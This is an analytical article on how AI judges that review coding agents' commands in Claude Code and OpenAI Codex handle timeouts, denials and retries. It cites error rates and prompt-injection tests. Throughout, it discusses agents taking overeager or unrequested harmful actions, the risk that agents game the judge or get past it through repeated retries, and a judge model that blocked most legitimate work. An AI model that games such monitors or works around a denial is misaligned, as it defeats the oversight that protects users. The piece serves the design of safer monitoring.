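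Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. If the safety systems flagged minor problems more often in auto mode, that would also lower the auto mode percentage.

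We can learn almost nothing about the judge from a third test, of instructions planted in web pages and other material. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models when nothing checked their actions.

As Anthropic acknowledged in March, someone who carefully reads every command may be worse off with auto mode. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

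### When part or all of the verdict is missing

If the second stage fails, Claude Code blocks the command. Only flagged commands reach that stage, so blocking has the same effect as keeping the first verdict. Interrupting this judge therefore makes it stricter, but its verdict is still based on everything it was given to read.

This limits the damage from interruptions. If one in five second-stage runs failed at random, the false-positive rate would rise from 0.4% to about 2%, based on the March figures, and the miss rate on overeager actions would fall from 17% to about 15%. A judge that always reasons and has the same 0.4% false-positive rate would block over 20% of harmless commands if it lost one verdict in five and failed closed. An attacker also gains little by making the second stage time out, because the command still won't run.

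Yang and colleagues found a real case of this. When they sent the recorded requests to Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the usual judge model, it refused all 197 second-stage requests. Approvals of out-of-scope actions fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but in a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134. A judge that blocks 60% of legitimate work is of little use for long, even if it is safe. Opus 5.5 also handled the first stage, so there might be fewer or more false alarms with the usual model in that stage.

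If the first stage fails too, Claude Code has no verdict at all. Anthropic's error guide describes several such cases and treats them differently:

| What went wrong | What happens to the command | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is overloaded, unreachable or too slow | It doesn't run | The agent tries again |
| The judge's answer is unreadable | It doesn't run | A retry usually succeeds |
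| A separate safety filter rejects the request to the judge | It doesn't run | The agent turns to other tasks, since a retry would fail again |
| The session is too long for the judge to read | The user decides, or it doesn't run if nobody is there | Claude Code or the user shortens the session |

The agent can still read files and edit the project in the meantime, because those actions don't need the judge. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review commands as part of the agent's own requests to the model. In these sessions, Claude Code also blocks a command if no verdict comes back. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the agent until the user sends another message.

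Claude Code also labels these blocks differently from real refusals, as OpenAI's Codex does with timeouts. The user sees that the check had no usable answer, rather than that the judge denied the command. The distinction also matters to the agent, because it should look for a safer approach after a real refusal, but the original command may be fine after a server error. Older versions treated a rejection by the separate safety filter as a real refusal and counted it towards the limits of three and 20 blocks. Current versions don't count it, and they tell the agent that nobody has judged the command unsafe.

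Claude Code has one check that doesn't fail closed. When a second agent finishes a task from the main agent, the judge reviews its work before the main agent reads the report. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the judge is unavailable, the report still goes through, with a note to verify the work first. By then the second agent's commands have already run, so withholding the report wouldn't undo them.

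## Codex Auto-review: treating a timeout as different from a refusal

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands without approval. It needs approval to go outside the sandbox, for example to use the network. Since April 2026, users have been able to hand these approvals to Auto-review, a second agent that reviews each request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that approval prompts frustrated users. Some switched the restrictions off, and a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python".

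Auto-review reasons before giving a verdict. Unlike Claude Code's judge, it doesn't give a fast first verdict, so when it runs out of time, the system can only apply its default.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Codex is about to delete the remote branches. The command needs the network, which the sandbox blocks by default, so Codex requests approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the judge receives the exact command and a shortened transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and its commands with their output, but never its hidden reasoning. So Auto-review, unlike Claude Code's judge, would receive the server's list of branches. The list could help it work out what the command would delete, but command output can also contain planted instructions.

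OpenAI's code for the first version, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, dates from March 2026, when the judge was called "Guardian". It shortened the transcript to about 10,000 tokens for the conversation and another 10,000 for commands and their output, so that long outputs couldn't take space from the user's instructions. It kept the user's messages first, then added recent entries until the space ran out. If the user's messages alone exceeded the limit, the judge got no transcript and had to rule without knowing what the user had asked for.

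The judge described in April is GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. Before rating an action's risk, it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low- and medium-risk actions can run if the policy allows them, high-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and critical-risk actions never run. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, may well be too vague to authorise deleting shared work.

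The command runs if the judge approves it. If the judge denies it, Codex could try deleting only the local branches, but that would need another review because the sandbox makes the folder where Git stores branches read-only.

### The published figures

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have required interrupting someone for all 720 actions.

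On synthetic tests, the judge denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections, which are attempts to redirect an agent through planted instructions. The 99.3% covers only injections aimed at running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to cases that weren't serious enough to block. Their red-teaming also found that people and AI systems could mislead the judge into approving commands.

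The judge approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved in March, so its false-positive rate appears to be about 0.9%. But people approve nearly everything, so some of those requests may have deserved a denial. The recall figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic tested its judge on real overeager actions.

OpenAI hasn't reported how often reviews timed out or how its tests counted them. If a test counted a timeout as a denial, as the March software did, every timeout on a harmful action would have raised recall even though the judge had given no verdict.

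OpenAI also appears not to have published new recall figures for later versions, although Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists changes to the judge as recently as November. According to Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, a new prompt in July made the judge flag ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft, and OpenAI reverted it. The April figures may therefore be a poor guide to the current judge.

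### What happens without a verdict

The March version gave the judge 90 seconds. If the judge hadn't finished by then, the software assigned a risk score of 100 out of 100 and denied the action, just as it would have if the judge had found the action dangerous. A failed connection or an unreadable answer had the same result. The standard denial message gave "unacceptable risk" as the reason, even though the judge hadn't found any.

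In April, OpenAI began separating timeouts from denials in Codex Auto-review, according to its release notes, reproduced in GitClear's *Codex* (2026). Timeouts now have their own guidance and their own entries in the history that users see. After a timeout, the action still doesn't run, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

After a real denial, the agent gets the judge's reason and a much stricter instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround or indirect means. It can continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. A follow-up to the first version, *prompt changes to guardian (#14263)*, clarified that the agent could still take the action if the user explicitly approved it after hearing about the risk.

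OpenAI's current documentation doesn't give a time limit in seconds or a number of retries after a timeout. Without a limit like the one in Claude Code, an agent could spend a long time querying a judge that isn't working.

Codex also fails closed on other faults, such as a lost review session or an answer it can't read. OpenAI doesn't describe separate guidance for these. They are no better evidence of danger than a timeout, so the agent should get the same message as after a timeout. Operators can tell the cases apart in the logs. The developer rhan-oai (2026), in *[codex-analytics] guardian review TTFT plumbing and emission* describes a record of each review's status, timing and reason for failure.

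### Why a denial should be final but a timeout shouldn't

Suppose 1% of the commands that reach the judge are harmful, which is probably high for ordinary work, and the judge has the error rates above. Out of 10,000 commands, it would deny about 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 89 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A denied command is then about 50% likely to be harmful. If timeouts happen at random, a command whose review timed out is still only 1% likely to be harmful.

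Timeouts may not be random. If reviews of harmful commands time out three times as often as reviews of harmless ones, a timeout raises the probability that the command is harmful to about 3%, which is above the 2% blocking threshold from the earlier examples. So it is right not to run the command, even while telling the agent that a timeout isn't proof of danger.

Retrying after a timeout gives the judge its first chance to rule, whereas retrying after a denial gives the agent another chance at a mistaken approval. The judge misses 9.7% of overeager actions, so if its mistakes were independent, an agent allowed three attempts at each action would get 26% of them through. Real mistakes are not fully independent, but Claude Code's judge did sometimes change its verdict when it ruled on the same command again.

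### Limits on repeated denials

Codex also interrupts an agent's turn, meaning its work on a single user message, after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues introduced automatic stopping partly to keep the agent from gaming the judge.

The second limit catches an agent that mixes denied requests with acceptable ones. If the judge denies every fourth request, there are never three denials in a row, but the turn ends at the 40th review. If it denies every sixth request, the agent never reaches either limit.

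It is unclear whether timeouts count towards the denial limits. OpenAI treats them separately from denials, and anything other than a denial resets the count of denials in a row. Read literally, this means a timeout resets that count too. Two denials, a timeout and two more denials would then not end the turn, although all four denials would count towards the limit of ten.

Counting timeouts as denials would probably be worse. With a 90-second limit, a slow server could end the turn after four and a half minutes, even if every command was harmless. It would be better to leave the denial count unchanged after a timeout and set a separate limit on timeouts, after which the agent stops and asks the user.

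A user who disagrees with a denial can pick the action from a list of up to ten recent ones and approve one retry. The judge reviews the action again, this time with the user's approval included, and can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Choosing the default

How failing closed compares with failing open depends a lot on whether the agent can try again.

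The table uses the earlier losses of 50 for a missed harm and 1 for a needless block, where a block means that the agent gives up on the action. We assume that a retry adds a loss of 0.1 for the delay, and that the second review finishes and has the error rates above.

| After a timeout | Expected loss, harmless command | Expected loss, harmful command |
|---|---|---|
| Run the command | 0 | 50 |
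| Block it for good | 1 | 0 |
| Block it, then retry the review | 0.11 | 4.95 |

Blocking a timed-out command for good is better than running it if more than the usual 2% of timed-out commands are harmful. Blocking it but letting the agent retry is better than running it if more than 0.24% are harmful, so telling the agent that it may try again makes failing closed much easier to justify. Blocking for good is better than allowing a retry only if more than about 15% are harmful, which is plausible after a denial but not after an ordinary timeout. However, an adversary may try to exhaust a judge's budget, so timeout statistics from normal use may not hold during an attack.

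The calculation also assumes that the retry works. If the judge is down for an hour, the agent can keep working in the sandbox, but it would soon need a review it couldn't get, since about one action in 14 needed review in OpenAI's snapshot.

Failing open is more reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo. If a missed harm has a loss of 2 instead of 50, running the command is better than retrying as long as fewer than about 6% of timed-out commands are harmful. But failing open only for reversible actions requires identifying them, and the judge that would normally do this has just timed out.

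It is safer to decide in advance which actions can skip review. Codex already lets the agent edit project files without a review, and users can add other folders to the sandbox or write narrow rules for particular commands. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using such rules to let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. These exemptions also reduce the number of reviews that could time out.

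Blocking an action is sometimes the dangerous choice. When an agent needs to cancel a leaked password or stop a program that is deleting data, each minute of delay may do more damage. An operator could allow a few exact commands in advance for these cases. The agent shouldn't be able to skip a review just by calling an action urgent, because an attacker could get it to do that.

The branch deletion can wait, since nothing else in the clean-up is likely to depend on it. The system could queue the command for review when the judge is available again and let the agent finish its other work. This wouldn't work for a download that the agent needs for its next step.

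A queue would also interrupt people less than sending every timeout straight to the user. If one review in 100 timed out, sending them all to the user would add about seven interruptions per 10,000 actions to the three in OpenAI's snapshot. With a queue, the user could deal with any reviews still unresolved at the end.

A queued command needs a fresh review just before it runs, because a colleague might have added work to one of the branches. Old approvals can also become invalid. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (2026) describes a September pre-release in which the judge's history survives a restart, but rolling the session back removes the matching entries. If those entries remained, the judge could remove the branches' last protection based on permission from a message the user had since withdrawn.
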